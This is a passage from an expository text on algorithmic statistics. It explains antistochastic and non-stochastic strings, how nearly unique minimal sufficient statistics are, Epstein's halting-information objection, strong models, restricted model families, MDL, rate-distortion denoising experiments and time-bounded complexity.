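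Levin found a version of this result in the 1970s, with an error on the order of the square root of the budget, but never published it because he did not believe that such strings could exist in the world. The theorem implies that strings of equal length and complexity can differ greatly in how complex their simplest sufficient models are. A model of a few bits is sufficient for the string of 5,000 coin tosses and 5,000 zeros, but another string of the same length and complexity has no sufficient model much simpler than the string itself.

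### Strings that no simple model explains

The highest permitted curve starts at n and falls by one bit per bit of budget until the budget reaches K(x), where it drops to zero. Vereshchagin and Shen call a string with this graph antistochastic. If such a string has 10,000 bits and complexity 5,000, every model of complexity below 5,000 gives a two-part description of about 10,000 bits, no shorter than the string itself. In effect, the only explanations of the string are the set of all 10,000-bit strings (or part of that set) and the string itself.

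Antistochastic strings can be recovered from only some of their bits. If we erase any 5,000 bits of this one, the other 5,000 determine the missing ones with only O(log n) extra bits. This follows from the counting argument above. Let A be the set of all 10,000-bit strings that agree with x on the remaining bits, which has log-size 5,000. The argument gives a model of the same log-size and of complexity K(A) − K(A|x), which by the chain rule equals K(x) − K(x|A). If we still needed 100 bits to determine x from A, this model would have complexity 4,900 and the two-part description would take 9,900 bits. But no model that simple gives a description much shorter than 10,000 bits, so we need almost no extra bits.

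The same strings settle how badly simple models can fail. Kolmogorov called a string (α, β)-stochastic if some model of complexity at most α gives it a randomness deficiency of at most β. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that, for some constant c, there are n-bit strings that are not (α, β)-stochastic whenever

α + β < n − c log n.

The proof uses an antistochastic string whose complexity is slightly above α. Every model within the budget gives a description of about n bits, so its optimality deficiency is about n − α, which is more than β. By the best-fit theorem, no model within the budget has a randomness deficiency much below n − α.

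This bound is nearly the best possible. If α + β exceeds n by a multiple of log n, we can divide the list of all n-bit strings into about 2ᵅ blocks of at most 2ᵝ strings, and the block that contains a given string is a model within both limits. An earlier result by Shen required 2α + β to be below n. For 10,000-bit strings with α = β, Shen's result proved that non-stochastic strings exist for limits up to about 3,300 bits, and the new bound raises this to about 5,000.

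Non-stochastic strings can also be almost incompressible. A million-bit string can have a complexity of about 999,000 bits and still have a randomness deficiency of about 1,000 bits in every model that is noticeably simpler than the string. Such a string is random only in Kolmogorov's "negative" sense. All of these are existence results. A randomised program almost never outputs a string that is far from stochastic.

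### How far the data determine the model

If two minimal sufficient statistics for the same string could describe quite different structures, the choice between them would be up to the observer. Vereshchagin and Shen summarise what is known by saying that minimal models of nearly the same complexity contain almost the same information. The exact theorem has a condition. Let A and B be sufficient statistics for x, both with an optimality deficiency below some slack ε. Suppose that every model simpler than A by s bits or more has an optimality deficiency that exceeds A's by at least ε plus a multiple of log n. Then

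K(A|B) = O(s + log n).

B doesn't have to be minimal. Any sufficient statistic, however much noise it includes, determines the minimal one up to about s bits, without using the data again. If A and B both satisfy the condition, each determines the other.

The proof is easiest to follow when A and B give two-part descriptions of the same length. A short program can convert any model of x into a standard model that is no more complex and gives an equally short description, up to O(log n). This standard model depends only on x and the length of the description, so A and B lead to the same one. By assumption, it is at most s bits simpler than A. The chain rule then implies that we can compute A from the standard model with about s extra bits. We can therefore compute A from B by computing the standard model first.

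The number s is small when the graph drops steeply to the sufficiency line, and the minimal model is then nearly unique. If the graph approaches the line gradually, so that making the model 100 bits simpler lengthens the whole description by only one bit, an error term of 40 bits makes s about 4,000, and the theorem allows the two models to differ by thousands of bits.

Where the graph falls by just one bit per bit of budget, uniqueness fails completely. Let x be a random string of 10,000 bits. One model contains all strings with the same first half as x, and another contains all strings with the same second half. Both have complexity 5,000 and log-size 5,000, and both are sufficient, but they share no information. Neither is minimal, since the set of all 10,000-bit strings is sufficient and far simpler. According to Vereshchagin and Vitányi, the number of smallest models at every budget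 is still at most polynomial in n, because each can be computed from the shortest program for x with O(log n) extra bits.

The theorem is the best reason to consider the account objective, but it guarantees very little for simple structures. The minimal model of the coin sequence takes about 13 bits, which is no more than the error term, so two models could meet the bound and share no information. The theorem guarantees that different observers will agree on something substantial only when the minimal model's complexity is much greater than log n.

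Observers may also receive the data in different encodings. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that recoding the data with a computable bijection f on the set of all strings shifts the graph by at most K(f) bits plus a constant. Applying f to every member of a model proves this, because it gives an equally large model of the recoded data.

However, the recoding must be defined on every string. If we replace x by its shortest program, we can recover either from the other with O(log n) extra bits, so by the usual measure they contain the same information. But a shortest program is incompressible, so its graph is that of pure noise, whatever structure x has. Two strings can therefore contain the same information in this sense and have quite different structures. The near-uniqueness theorem uses the same measure, so it shows that minimal models contain the same information but doesn't show that they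 organise it in the same way.

### Competing explanations of the same data

Vereshchagin and Shen illustrate the practical meaning of the best-fit theorem with a contest in which several scientists try to explain the same data x. Each proposes a set A that contains x and a program p that prints A. Ideally, we would keep only the proposals in which x has negligible randomness deficiency in A, so that no feature of the data remains unexplained, and then choose the one with the shortest program.

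But no program computes the randomness deficiency or K, and a scientist whose model fits perfectly has no general way to prove it. The length of p plus log |A| is known for every proposal. The best-fit theorem justifies judging proposals by this sum, because a proposal that minimizes it within a complexity budget also fits about as well as any model within that budget can.

Vereshchagin and Vitányi describe the same contest as a computer search that runs all programs up to a given length in parallel and keeps the proposal with the smallest sum so far. A rejected proposal never returns, so the search eventually settles, although nobody can tell when. At every stage the sum is an upper bound on K(x) plus the randomness deficiency, up to a constant. If the sum falls by more than a certain multiple of log n, the fit improves too, unless the gain comes only from a shorter program for a set already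 found. A search that minimised the randomness deficiency directly would also settle eventually, but until then it would give no such bound and could return to a model it had rejected.

Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that no algorithm can find a minimal sufficient statistic from x and K(x), even approximately. An algorithm that searches through models can recognise a sufficient one, because the model's two-part description length equals K(x), but a simpler sufficient model might still turn up later.

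## The objection that minimal models describe the halting problem

The proof that minimal models are nearly unique used a standard model, which a short program can compute from any other model of the same string. Every string has standard models, but nearly all the information in them is about which programs halt. Vereshchagin and Shen write that this "looks like a failure", because a model of a recording should describe the recording.

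### A model cut from the list of simple strings

To build a standard model of a string x of complexity k, we run all programs of up to k bits in parallel and list each new output as it appears. The list eventually contains every string of complexity at most k, including x. Let Ωₖ be the number of strings on the finished list. As noted earlier, this number is about k bits long in binary and incompressible.

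We then cut the list into blocks whose sizes are the powers of two in the binary form of Ωₖ, largest first. If the list had 13 strings, Ωₖ would be 1101 in binary, because 13 = 8 + 4 + 1. The blocks would hold the first eight strings, the next four and the last one. The standard model of x is the block that contains x, so if x is the tenth string, its model consists of strings 9 to 12.

To print this block, a program needs k, the two leading digits of the count, and the number of digits that follow them. From these it can compute that the block has four members and ends at the twelfth string (1100 in binary). It generates the list up to that string, prints the last four and halts. The standard model is therefore a complete list, as the definition requires.

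In general, specifying a block of 2ʲ strings takes about k − j leading digits of Ωₖ, and specifying the position of x in the block takes j bits. These add up to k, so the standard model lies on the sufficiency line, with an error of O(log k). The largest block holds more than half of the list, so most strings of complexity k have a standard model that takes only a few bits beyond those needed to specify k. A string that appears late in the list falls into a small block, and its model includes many digits of Ωₖ.

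The data determine how many digits the model includes, but not their values. The first i digits of Ωₖ contain the same information as Ωᵢ, the corresponding count for complexity i, with an error of O(log k). Someone who knows these digits can run the list until only about 2ᵏ⁻ⁱ strings are missing. By then, apart from the logarithmic error, every program of up to i bits that ever halts has halted. A standard model of complexity i is therefore equivalent to a record of which programs of up to i bits halt.

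Choosing a more natural model of the same complexity doesn't avoid the problem. The near-uniqueness proof shows that if the graph drops steeply at the complexity of a minimal model, that model and a standard model determine each other. All such minimal models of complexity i therefore contain nearly the same information as Ωᵢ, whichever strings they describe.

Vereshchagin and Shen give the example of an old recording, digitised with its dust and scratches. If two unrelated recordings both had clear-cut minimal models of 5,000 bits, the two models would contain nearly the same information. This conflicts with the hope that a minimal model would describe the music and the general character of the noise, and leave the individual scratches to the second part of the description.

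Observers would agree on these models even if they listed the simple strings in different orders, because changing the order changes the logarithm of the number of strings after x by only O(log k). Agreement therefore does not guarantee that a model is informative about the data, since the observers may all have found the same fact about computation.

### Complex minimal models require halting information

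Gács, Tromp and Vitányi proved in 2001 that a string can have a complex minimal model only if it contains a lot of halting information. Epstein (2024), in *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions*, restates the result, which Epstein believes is not widely known. Write I(x : H) for the halting information of an n-bit string x, where H is the halting sequence. Then

complexity of the minimal sufficient statistic of x ≤ I(x : H) + O(log n).

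The proof uses the standard model. Suppose x appears so late in the list that its block takes r digits of Ωₖ to specify. The block and everything after it then contain only about 2ᵏ⁻ʳ strings. A program with access to the halting sequence can complete the list, find these strings and pick out x with about k − r bits. The halting sequence therefore shortens the description of x by about r bits, which is also about the complexity of the standard model.

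The converse is false. Nearly all the bits of Ωₖ are halting information, but Ωₖ is incompressible, so when it is the data, the set of all strings of its length is a sufficient model that takes only a few bits to describe.

The bound has a surprising consequence for ordinary data such as the table of planetary observations, where it implies that the planets' masses count as noise. Suppose the masses and starting positions of the planets take 1,000 bits and can't be compressed. A model that specifies them is not minimal, because we can replace it with the set of all tables that the law of gravity produces from any 1,000-bit choice of masses and starting positions, with measurement errors of the usual size. The new model is about 1,000 bits simpler, and locating our table within it takes about 1,000 more bits, so the total hardly changes. In the same way, the tune on an old recording would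 count as noise along with the scratches.

The coin sequence with 3,333 heads also has a competing model. The sequence's complexity is about 9,189 bits, and a typical sequence of this kind appears early in the list of strings of at most that complexity. Its standard model therefore consists of the number 9,189 and a few digits of the count of strings in that list. Specifying this model takes about as many bits as specifying the number of heads, up to the error term. The theorems give no way to distinguish this model, which hardly describes anything, from the one that describes a biased coin.

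### How rarely non-stochastic strings appear

The algorithmic probability of a string is the probability that the universal machine prints it when coin tosses supply the program. Up to a constant factor it equals 2⁻ᴷ⁽ˣ⁾, and no randomised program can output x with a probability that exceeds it by more than a constant factor, which depends on the program. Recall that a string is (α, β)-stochastic if some model of complexity at most α gives it a randomness deficiency of at most β. For every n and α, the n-bit strings that are not (α, α)-stochastic have a total algorithmic probability of at most

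2^(−α + O(log n)).

Strings without good simple models have a small total probability because they contain a lot of halting information. If a string has no good model of complexity up to α, then its standard model is more complex than α, and the string has at least α − O(log n) bits of halting information. For any fixed sequence u, if knowing u shortens the description of a string x by at least d bits, then 2⁻ᴷ⁽ˣ⁾ ≤ 2⁻ᵈ · 2⁻ᴷ⁽ˣ|ᵘ⁾. The terms 2⁻ᴷ⁽ˣ|ᵘ⁾ add up to at most 1 over all strings, so the strings that meet this condition have a total probability of at most 2⁻ᵈ. Vereshchagin and Shen note that this argument gives a stronger result than the original proof, because it also covers strings whose simple models all leave a deficiency of just a multiple of log n.

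For strings of 10,000 bits and α = 500, the bound is 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ times a fixed power of 10,000. Processing the output further hardly helps produce a non-stochastic string, because a computation f can add at most about K(f) bits of information about the halting problem to its input. A program that contains a non-stochastic string can print it, but someone would first have to find the string.

### The independence postulate

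These results concern computation and chance. Leonid Levin proposed a broader principle, the independence postulate, which applies to everything in the physical world. As Epstein formulates it, let a be a sequence that an n-bit mathematical statement defines, and let b be a sequence that we can locate in the physical world with k bits of instructions, such as an internet address. Then

I(a : b) < k + n + c

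for some small constant c. A short statement defines the halting sequence. If 500 bits are enough to locate a file, the file therefore contains little more than 500 bits of halting information, even if it is a billion bits long. The limit depends on the length of the address because a long enough address could itself spell out halting information.

Epstein concludes from the postulate and the bound on minimal models that strings with more than negligible halting information are purely mathematical constructions. On this view, algorithmic statistics "does not study strings in the physical world", and the unrestricted structure function cannot be used to distinguish good models from bad ones. Epstein infers that a useful division into model and noise requires substantial limits on the allowed models and encodings.

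This argument rests partly on theorems, which establish that halting information limits the complexity of the minimal model, that a computation adds at most about its own length in halting information, and that chance rarely adds more than a few bits. No theorem rules out a physical process that no computer could imitate, even with coin tosses. The postulate rules out such a process by assumption.

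Epstein notes that the postulate conflicts with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. On that interpretation, measuring the spins of a million electrons creates a world in which the results match a long stretch of Chaitin's Ω, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts. The first m digits of Ω contain nearly the same information as Ωₘ. Someone who rejects the postulate for this reason can still rely on the probability bound and expect never to encounter such data.

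Even with the postulate, the claim that the theory does not study physical strings is too strong, because the bound shows that their minimal models have very few bits. Strings with such small minimal models can still differ as much as the coin sequence and the string of zeros do. The bound rules out structure that takes thousands of bits to describe, but a regularity of a few dozen bits can still appear as a large drop at the left edge of the graph. The O(log n) errors there make it hard to say which model is responsible for the drop.

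Epstein also argues that the class of all finite sets, unlike the class of Markov chains, is not falsifiable in Karl Popper's sense. In a Markov chain, the probability of each bit depends on a fixed number of preceding bits. If the binary numbers 0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on are written without spaces, every pattern of digits is in the long run as frequent as in fair coin tosses. A Markov chain can therefore hardly compress the sequence, although a short program prints it, so data can count against the class of Markov chains. With finite sets and Kolmogorov complexity, every string with little halting information reaches the sufficiency line within a few dozen bits, so no ordinary data could count against the class.

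Semenov and colleagues also appealed to Popper, correctly arguing that a shorter description of the data can refute a single model, such as a fair coin. The class of all finite sets, however, was never meant to exclude any data, so it is not a defect in itself that the class is unfalsifiable. The objection matters because the simplest sufficient model in the class is almost always nearly trivial, so it doesn't help us choose between explanations.

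### Structure as extreme running time

The planetary example works because a computer can generate the table in a reasonable time. The same step applies to any string x whose shortest program finishes within a time limit t that takes few bits to specify. The model is the set of all outputs that programs of up to K(x) bits produce within t steps. A program can print this set by running all of those programs for t steps. The set's log-size is about K(x), so the two-part description exceeds K(x) only by the few bits needed to specify t and K(x). If the law of gravity takes 500 bits to write down, those bits move into the table's position in the set too.

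A time limit can be enormous and still take few bits to specify. For a string of n bits, the limit 2^(2ⁿ) takes little more than log n bits to specify, and no physical computer could run for that long even for moderate n. A string therefore has a complex minimal model only if its shortest program runs longer than any time limit with a short description.

This is why the structure function also describes the trade-off between program length and running time, which we saw earlier as one form of the main theorem of algorithmic statistics. Let the busy-beaver number B(i) again be the largest number of complexity at most i. If x has a model of complexity i and log-size j, every member of the model has a program of about i + j bits. Given the model, we can run programs until they have printed all its members. The time this takes has complexity about i, so it is at most about B(i). Therefore x has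 a program of about i + j bits that finishes within that time.

Conversely, suppose x has a program of i + j bits that finishes within B(i) steps. We cannot compute B(i), but we can estimate it from below by running all programs of up to i bits, and the estimate rises at most about 2ⁱ times. Each time it rises, we list the new strings that programs of i + j bits print within that many steps. This gives about 2ⁱ⁺ʲ strings in 2ⁱ portions. Splitting the larger portions into pieces of at most 2ʲ strings still leaves about 2ⁱ portions, so specifying the one that contains x takes about i bits.

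A program of nearly 10,000 bits can quickly print the non-stochastic string of 10,000 bits and complexity 9,000, because it can contain the string itself. But a program close to the minimum of 9,000 bits must run for about B(9,000) steps, a number larger than any that has a description much shorter than 9,000 bits.

In 1988, Charles Bennett proposed running time as a measure of an object's value and called this measure logical depth. In the passage that Vereshchagin and Shen quote, Bennett considers an almanac that gives the positions of the moon and planets for a hundred years. It contains no more information than the equations of motion and the initial conditions, but it saves its owner the work of calculating the positions. A typical sequence of coin tosses contains a lot of information but doesn't save anyone work. Bennett wanted to measure the work that a message's sender has plausibly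 done and its receiver doesn't have to repeat.

One of Bennett's tentative definitions of the depth of x at significance level s is the least time in which a program at most s bits longer than the shortest can print x. His final definition is the least running time of any program for x that cannot be compressed by s or more bits. This excludes programs that are fast only because of redundant extra bits. If we measure time in busy-beaver numbers, both definitions give the same curve as the structure function, with the axes exchanged and an error of O(log n).

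However, the almanac and the digits of π, Bennett's examples of objects with a non-trivial history, are not deep on this scale. A computer can produce both within a time that takes few bits to specify, so they belong at the left edge of the graph. Bennett was interested in much shorter times, where the difference between a quick calculation and a long one matters in practice. Epstein reads the structure function as characterising strings whose shortest programs take astronomically long to run. On that reading, it measures a real property of strings, but not the kind of structure people look for in data.

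### Models that a short total program can find

Vereshchagin (2010), in *Algorithmic Minimal Sufficient Statistics*, had already proposed a stricter definition for a related reason. Let y be one of the antistochastic strings that Vereshchagin constructs, with length 10,000 bits and complexity 5,000, and let x be y followed by 5,000 random bits. The natural model A is the set of all 15,000-bit strings that begin with y. Its complexity and log-size are both 5,000, so it is sufficient, and no much simpler model is sufficient.

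A second model, B, contains every member of A and every 15,000-bit string of complexity below 5,000. The added strings increase the log-size by at most about one bit. They don't noticeably increase the model's complexity, because Ω₅₀₀₀ is enough to compute both y and the added strings. B is therefore also a minimal sufficient statistic and has nearly the same information as A, although about half of its members may be unrelated to x.

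The difference between A and B appears when we treat them as data and look for models of them. Removing noise from x should leave an object whose graph is that of x without the part due to noise. A is such an object, since it is equivalent to y. The simplest set of log-size 7,500 that contains A has a complexity of about 2,500 bits, while the simplest that contains B has a complexity of about 5,000 bits. Two models can thus contain the same information, in the usual sense, but organise it quite differently.

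The usual sense is too weak because it ignores running time. K(y|x) is small if some short program turns x into y, even if that program takes a busy-beaver time and never halts on other inputs. Total conditional complexity, CT(y|x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs y on input x and halts on every input. The running time of such a program is bounded by a computable function of its input. If CT(y|x) and CT(x|y) are both small, a simple computable bijection turns one string into the other, and the two strings have nearly the same structure function.

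A model A of x is ε-strong if CT(A|x) ≤ ε, and strong if ε is small, typically a multiple of log n. The older definitions required total programs from the model to the data, and Vereshchagin also requires them from the data to the model. Every sufficient model has a small K(A|x), but its CT(A|x) may be large.

For the coin sequence, the set of all strings with 3,333 ones is strong, because a program that counts ones halts on every input. The obvious program for finding a standard model lists the strings of complexity at most k until x appears and then completes the block containing x, so it runs forever on a string of higher complexity. Vereshchagin and Shen prove that a model is strong exactly when it belongs, up to a small change, to a simple partition, a rule that sorts strings into non-overlapping classes. This brings the definition closer to Fisher's, where a statistic also sorts the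 possible data into classes.

The stricter definition solves the problem with B, because every strong sufficient model has the graph we would expect after removing the noise from x. The definition also improves the near-uniqueness theorem. If A is a strong sufficient model, and no noticeably simpler model does nearly as well, then a short total program can compute A from any other sufficient model. Two such minimal models are therefore equivalent in the stricter sense, and match in how their information is organised as well as in how much they contain.

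Requiring models to be strong can also exclude the standard models while keeping a natural one. Vereshchagin and Shen present an example due to Milovanov in which x consists of the 10,000-bit string y followed by 10,000 coin tosses. The complexity of x is about 15,000. The set of all 20,000-bit strings that begin with y is a strong model, with complexity 5,000 and log-size 10,000. No standard model with similar complexity and log-size is strong, provided the strings are long enough.

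To see why, suppose a short total program could find such a standard model from x. By the improved uniqueness theorem, another short total program p could then find it from y alone. Since p halts on every input, we can run it on all 10,000-bit strings and collect the first member of each block it outputs. This collection has a short description and at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ members, so each member has complexity well below 15,000 and eventually appears in the list. Once they have all appeared, the list has reached the block of x, and only about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings are missing. The number of missing strings can be written in about 10,000 bits, so we could describe Ω₁₅₀₀₀ in little more than 10,000 bits, which is impossible because Ω₁₅₀₀₀ is incompressible.

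### Normal strings, strange strings and open questions

A string is normal if, at every level of complexity, some strong model fits it about as well as any other model does. Otherwise it is strange. The precise definitions set separate limits on the length of the total program and on how much worse the strong models may fit.

All antistochastic strings are normal, because the set of strings that share the first i bits of x is always strong and does about as well as any model of complexity i. More generally, every permitted curve is approximately the structure function of some normal string, though the known error is of order √(n log n), larger than the usual O(log n). If a normal string has a strong minimal model, that model is also normal, again with an error of at least about √n log n. Removing the noise from such a string therefore leaves it normal, up to errors of this size.

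Vereshchagin asked in 2010 whether a string with a clear-cut minimal model must also have a strong one. It need not, as strange strings show. One such string has 9,000 bits, complexity 6,000, and an ordinary sufficient model with complexity 3,000 and log-size 3,000. If we admit only models that a total program of up to 3,000 bits can compute from the string, every admitted model much simpler than the string gives a two-part description of about 9,000 bits. That is no shorter than the description given by the set of all 9,000-bit strings. The string therefore has structure under the ordinary definition that it lacks under the stricter one.

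Strange strings are rare among all strings of a given length, since for most strings the set of all strings of that length is a strong minimal model. But in some sets nearly every member is strange, so a random draw from such a set would almost certainly produce a strange string. Describing such a set takes many bits, about 3,000 in our example, and a typical member has about as much halting information. The probability bound therefore makes these strange strings as unlikely to turn up in practice as other strings with complex minimal models.

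The improved uniqueness theorem assumes that A is minimal among all sufficient models. So it may not cover the simplest strong sufficient model for a strange string, which may be much more complex than the simplest sufficient model. The survey by Vereshchagin and Shen left open whether a short total program can compute this simplest strong model from every other strong sufficient model, or even from another one that is just as simple. If not, observers who accept only strong models could still disagree about a strange string.

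Another open conjecture is that two strong sufficient models with few members in common can always be merged, up to small errors, into a simpler model that a short total program can compute from either one. For a random string, one model might fix the first half of the bits and another the middle half. The merged model fixes only the second quarter, which contains the bits that both models fix.

### Whether strong models answer Epstein's objection

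Strong models do not solve the problem for ordinary data. A program that ignores its input and simply prints a set A halts on every input, so

CT(A|x) ≤ K(A) + O(1).

Every simple model is therefore strong. If x has little halting information, its standard model at k = K(x) takes only O(log n) bits, so it passes the new test at the usual level of error. The condition can exclude standard models only when they are complex, which requires x to contain a lot of halting information. According to the independence postulate, such strings don't occur in nature, and the probability bound implies that a computer should almost never produce one.

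Even in Milovanov's example, the stricter definition does not remove the halting information. The strong model is the set of strings that begin with y, and y contains nearly the same information as Ω₅₀₀₀. This model differs from the standard one in how a program can compute it from the data, but both contain the same 5,000 bits in the ordinary sense.

The definition does not narrow the choice of model for the coin sequence. The set of strings with 3,333 ones is strong, but so is the standard model that contains almost no information, and both are too simple for the improved uniqueness theorem to connect them.

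## Limiting the models or the observer's computing power

Epstein recommends limiting the models and encodings. These limits can exclude the standard models even for ordinary data, where requiring strong models does not help. With these limits, information that the unrestricted theory counts as noise can count as structure instead.

Suppose a string x starts with 1,000 coin tosses, repeats them exactly, and continues with 8,000 new tosses. Its complexity is about 9,000 bits. If we allow all finite sets as models, the minimal sufficient statistic is the set of 10,000-bit strings whose second thousand bits copy the first. This set takes only a few bits to describe, and all the tosses are noise. Now suppose we allow only sets of the form "all 10,000-bit strings that begin with u". If u is the repeated block written twice, the model takes 1,000 bits and the position of x in the set takes 8,000,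 so the model is sufficient. Any noticeably shorter u gives a longer total. The restriction therefore moves 1,000 bits of coin tosses into the structure of a string with almost no halting information. Similarly, a family whose models had to state the planets' masses would put those masses back into the model.

### Restricted families that keep the main theorems

Vereshchagin and Shen treat a restriction as partial knowledge about the source. We know that the data are a random member of some set in a fixed family, but not which set. Most of the theory survives if the family meets three conditions:

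- A program can list the sets in the family.
- For every n, the family contains the set of all n-bit strings.
- Smaller sets from the family can cover any larger one economically. Covering a set A with sets of at most c members takes at least |A|/c of them, and the family must need at most a fixed polynomial in n times that number to cover the n-bit strings in A.

The covering condition replaces the step of cutting a model into equal blocks, since the blocks might not belong to the family.

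Hamming balls meet all three conditions. A Hamming ball consists of all strings that differ from a centre y in at most r positions, which makes it a natural model if a noisy channel has flipped up to r bits of y. Choosing centres at random shows why relatively few balls can cover all n-bit strings. If each ball contains V strings, a given string lies outside all N random balls with probability (1 − V/2ⁿ)ᴺ. Once N reaches about n · 2ⁿ/V, this probability is below 2⁻ⁿ, so some choice of centres covers all 2ⁿ strings. This number of balls is only about n times 2ⁿ/V, the minimum needed if no balls overlapped.

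In any such family, the structure function still falls by at least about one bit for each extra bit of budget. If a string has many models in the family, it still has a simpler one there, although this is much harder to prove. The shortest two-part description using a model from the family therefore still gives the best fit in the family, up to O(log n). The connection with busy-beaver running times has no obvious counterpart here.

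All the curves that were possible before remain possible, but with an error of order √(n log n) instead of log n. For a string of 10,000 bits, the larger error is several hundred bits times an unknown constant.

A string's restricted curve can differ greatly from its unrestricted one, because a string with an excellent simple model among all finite sets may have none among Hamming balls. Among strings of 10,000 bits, a Hamming ball of radius 1,100 has about 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ members. Vereshchagin and Shen show that some set E of about 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ strings is so scattered that no ball of this radius contains more than 10,000 of them. A program can find such a set by exhaustive search, so E takes few bits to describe, and it is a sufficient model for a typical member x, whose complexity is about 5,000. But anyone who knows a ball of this radius around x needs only about 13 more bits to pick x out of the members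 of E inside it. The ball must therefore have a complexity of about 5,000. Its two-part description of x takes about 10,000 bits, as many as for a string with no regularity, and balls noticeably simpler than x give no shorter a description.

Epstein sees an obstacle to using restricted structure functions for real data. The proof that every curve occurs uses the halting sequence to construct a string from the curve. Given that sequence, the string is no more complex than the curve, so nearly all of its information is halting information, and under the independence postulate it does not occur in nature. Epstein grants that proving many strings share a given curve might avoid the obstacle. This is easy to prove for particular curves. Short randomised programs produce both the string with the repeated block and the members of E, so nearly all such strings have little halting information. Epstein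 leaves the question open for curves in general.

### Minimum description length

Statisticians already work with a limited class of models. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen developed, tells them to choose the model M that minimises

L(M) + L(D|M),

where L(M) is the length of the model in some agreed code and L(D|M) is the length of the data D when we encode them with the help of M. The class is usually narrow, and both codes are easy to compute.

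Epstein's example is the class of Markov chains of every order, where the order is the number of preceding bits that determine the probabilities for the next one. Here L(M) is the length of the chain's parameters, and L(D|M) is log 1/P(D), where P(D) is the probability that the chain gives the data. Suppose each bit of a 10,000-bit string repeats the previous bit with probability 0.9:

- A chain of order zero treats the bits as independent and needs about 10,000 bits.
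- A chain of order one has two parameters, the probability of a 1 after a 0 and after a 1. Data of this length determine each to within about one part in a hundred, so seven bits per parameter are enough. The total is about 14 + 4,690 = 4,704 bits.
- A chain of order two has four parameters. The extra two cost 14 bits and typically save only one or two.
- A chain of order ten has 1,024 parameters, which take about 7,200 bits and save far less than that.

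The principle selects order one. Anyone can check the calculation, so statisticians who accept the same class and codes will agree, as with Fisher's criterion. However, they will treat any regularity that no chain in the class can express as noise, such as the pattern in the binary numbers written in order without spaces. Epstein considers the link between this practice and algorithmic statistics tenuous, because the general theory lacks the limits that make the practice useful.

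### Rate-distortion theory for a single object

An observer can specify which errors matter instead of listing the permitted models. Rate-distortion theory, which goes back to Shannon, studies how small the error in a compressed message can be for a given number of bits. The classical theory averages over an assumed source of messages. Vereshchagin and Vitányi's *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity* develops a version for a single object.

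A representation y of the data x has a rate, K(y), and a distortion d(x,y), which measures how far y is from x. For each rate r, the best achievable distortion is

dₓ(r) = min { d(x,y) : K(y) ≤ r }.

Every representation y of an object x also defines a model of x, the set of all objects exactly as far from y as x is. Choosing a distortion measure therefore restricts the models to a particular family. A two-part description of x gives y and the distance, and then the position of x in that set. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that a representation with the least distortion at its rate also leaves the smallest randomness deficiency. The simplest representation whose model is sufficient is then a denoised version of x.

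De Rooij and Vitányi, in *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, tried this on small images and a text. They replaced K(y) with the compressed length of y under their own block-sorting compressor, which is similar to bzip2. An exhaustive search could handle only objects that compress to about 25 bits, so they used a genetic algorithm that combined and mutated a pool of candidates and tended to discard those that were worse than another on both length and distortion. The search took weeks for the more complex objects.

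The clearest success was a 64-by-64-pixel black-and-white picture of a cross with 377 pixels inverted. The noisy picture compressed to 3,179 bits. The minimal sufficient representation took 260 bits and differed from the clean cross in only three pixels. A simple filter, which inverts a pixel if most of its neighbours have the other colour, left 40 wrong pixels, nearly all along the edges of the cross, because it uses only each pixel's surroundings and cannot represent a straight line.

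They also corrupted a 733-byte passage from Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray* with 68 random character insertions, deletions and changes. The compressor could use the rest of the novel's first two chapters as background. Denoising reduced the distance to the original from 68 edits to 46, repairing 26 errors and introducing four. Some failed repairs produced the wrong English word. For example, the noise had turned "learned" into "JeaFned", which denoising changed to "yearned". With the background text, the clean passage compressed to 1,746 bits instead of 3,344, which shows how much the apparent structure depends on what the observer already knows.

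A small greyscale photograph of a mouse gave weaker results. Without added noise, the picture itself was the only sufficient representation. After de Rooij and Vitányi added noise, the minimal sufficient representation looked much cleaner but was too simple. Its difference from the original still showed lighter and darker patches.

De Rooij and Vitányi attribute this mainly to the compressor. It uses 2,736 bits to encode the noise in the cross, although about 1,810 are enough to specify which 377 pixels changed. As a result, the two-part description of the noisy cross takes about 2,100 bits, far less than the 3,179 bits of direct compression. This could not happen if the compressor measured K(x). At low rates the mouse appears as a set of rectangles, probably because the compressor compresses rectangles better than circles. The experiments show that the method can work when the picture is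 compressible and the distortion measure suits the noise, but de Rooij and Vitányi had to choose that measure separately for each kind of object.

### When an observer cannot tell a simple string from noise

So far, the limits have applied to the models, while the observer could compute for any length of time. Limiting the observer's computing time changes what counts as structure and what counts as noise, even for very simple strings.

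A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a long string. No test that runs in polynomial time (at most a fixed power of the input length) can distinguish its outputs from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. Suppose such a generator turns 256 bits into a million. The output's complexity is little more than 256 bits, and an observer with unlimited time can try all 2²⁵⁶ seeds until one produces the output. An observer with realistic resources cannot complete this search, so the output looks like noise to that observer.

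This reasoning assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute, but no fast algorithm can invert them for more than a negligible fraction of random inputs. Modern cryptography relies on them, but nobody has proved that they exist, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a generator is secure, no fast probability model can compress its outputs appreciably on average. Suppose a fast program P assigns a probability to every n-bit string. The probabilities add up to 1, so at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵗ strings can have a probability of 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁻ᵗ⁾ or more, and a string of coin tosses is one of them with probability at most 2⁻ᵗ. If the generator's outputs were among these strings noticeably more often, P would provide a fast test for telling the outputs from coin tosses. Adding up these bounds for all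 values of t shows that P saves at most about one bit on average, plus a negligible term.

The average over seeds is essential because each individual output has a short, fast program that contains the seed and prints the string, even though the observer cannot feasibly find that program. Limiting the running time of programs therefore does not make an individual pseudorandom string complex.

### Epiplexity

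Finzi and colleagues show that Koppel's sophistication becomes trivial if we add a time limit in the obvious way, by replacing K(x) with the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. Koppel requires the model to halt on every input, which rules out the universal machine when there is no time limit. With the limit, we can add a clock that stops the universal machine after t steps and makes it print 0 if it has not finished. This clocked machine can serve as the model for every string, taking the shortest program that prints the string in time as its input, so sophistication again drops to a constant.

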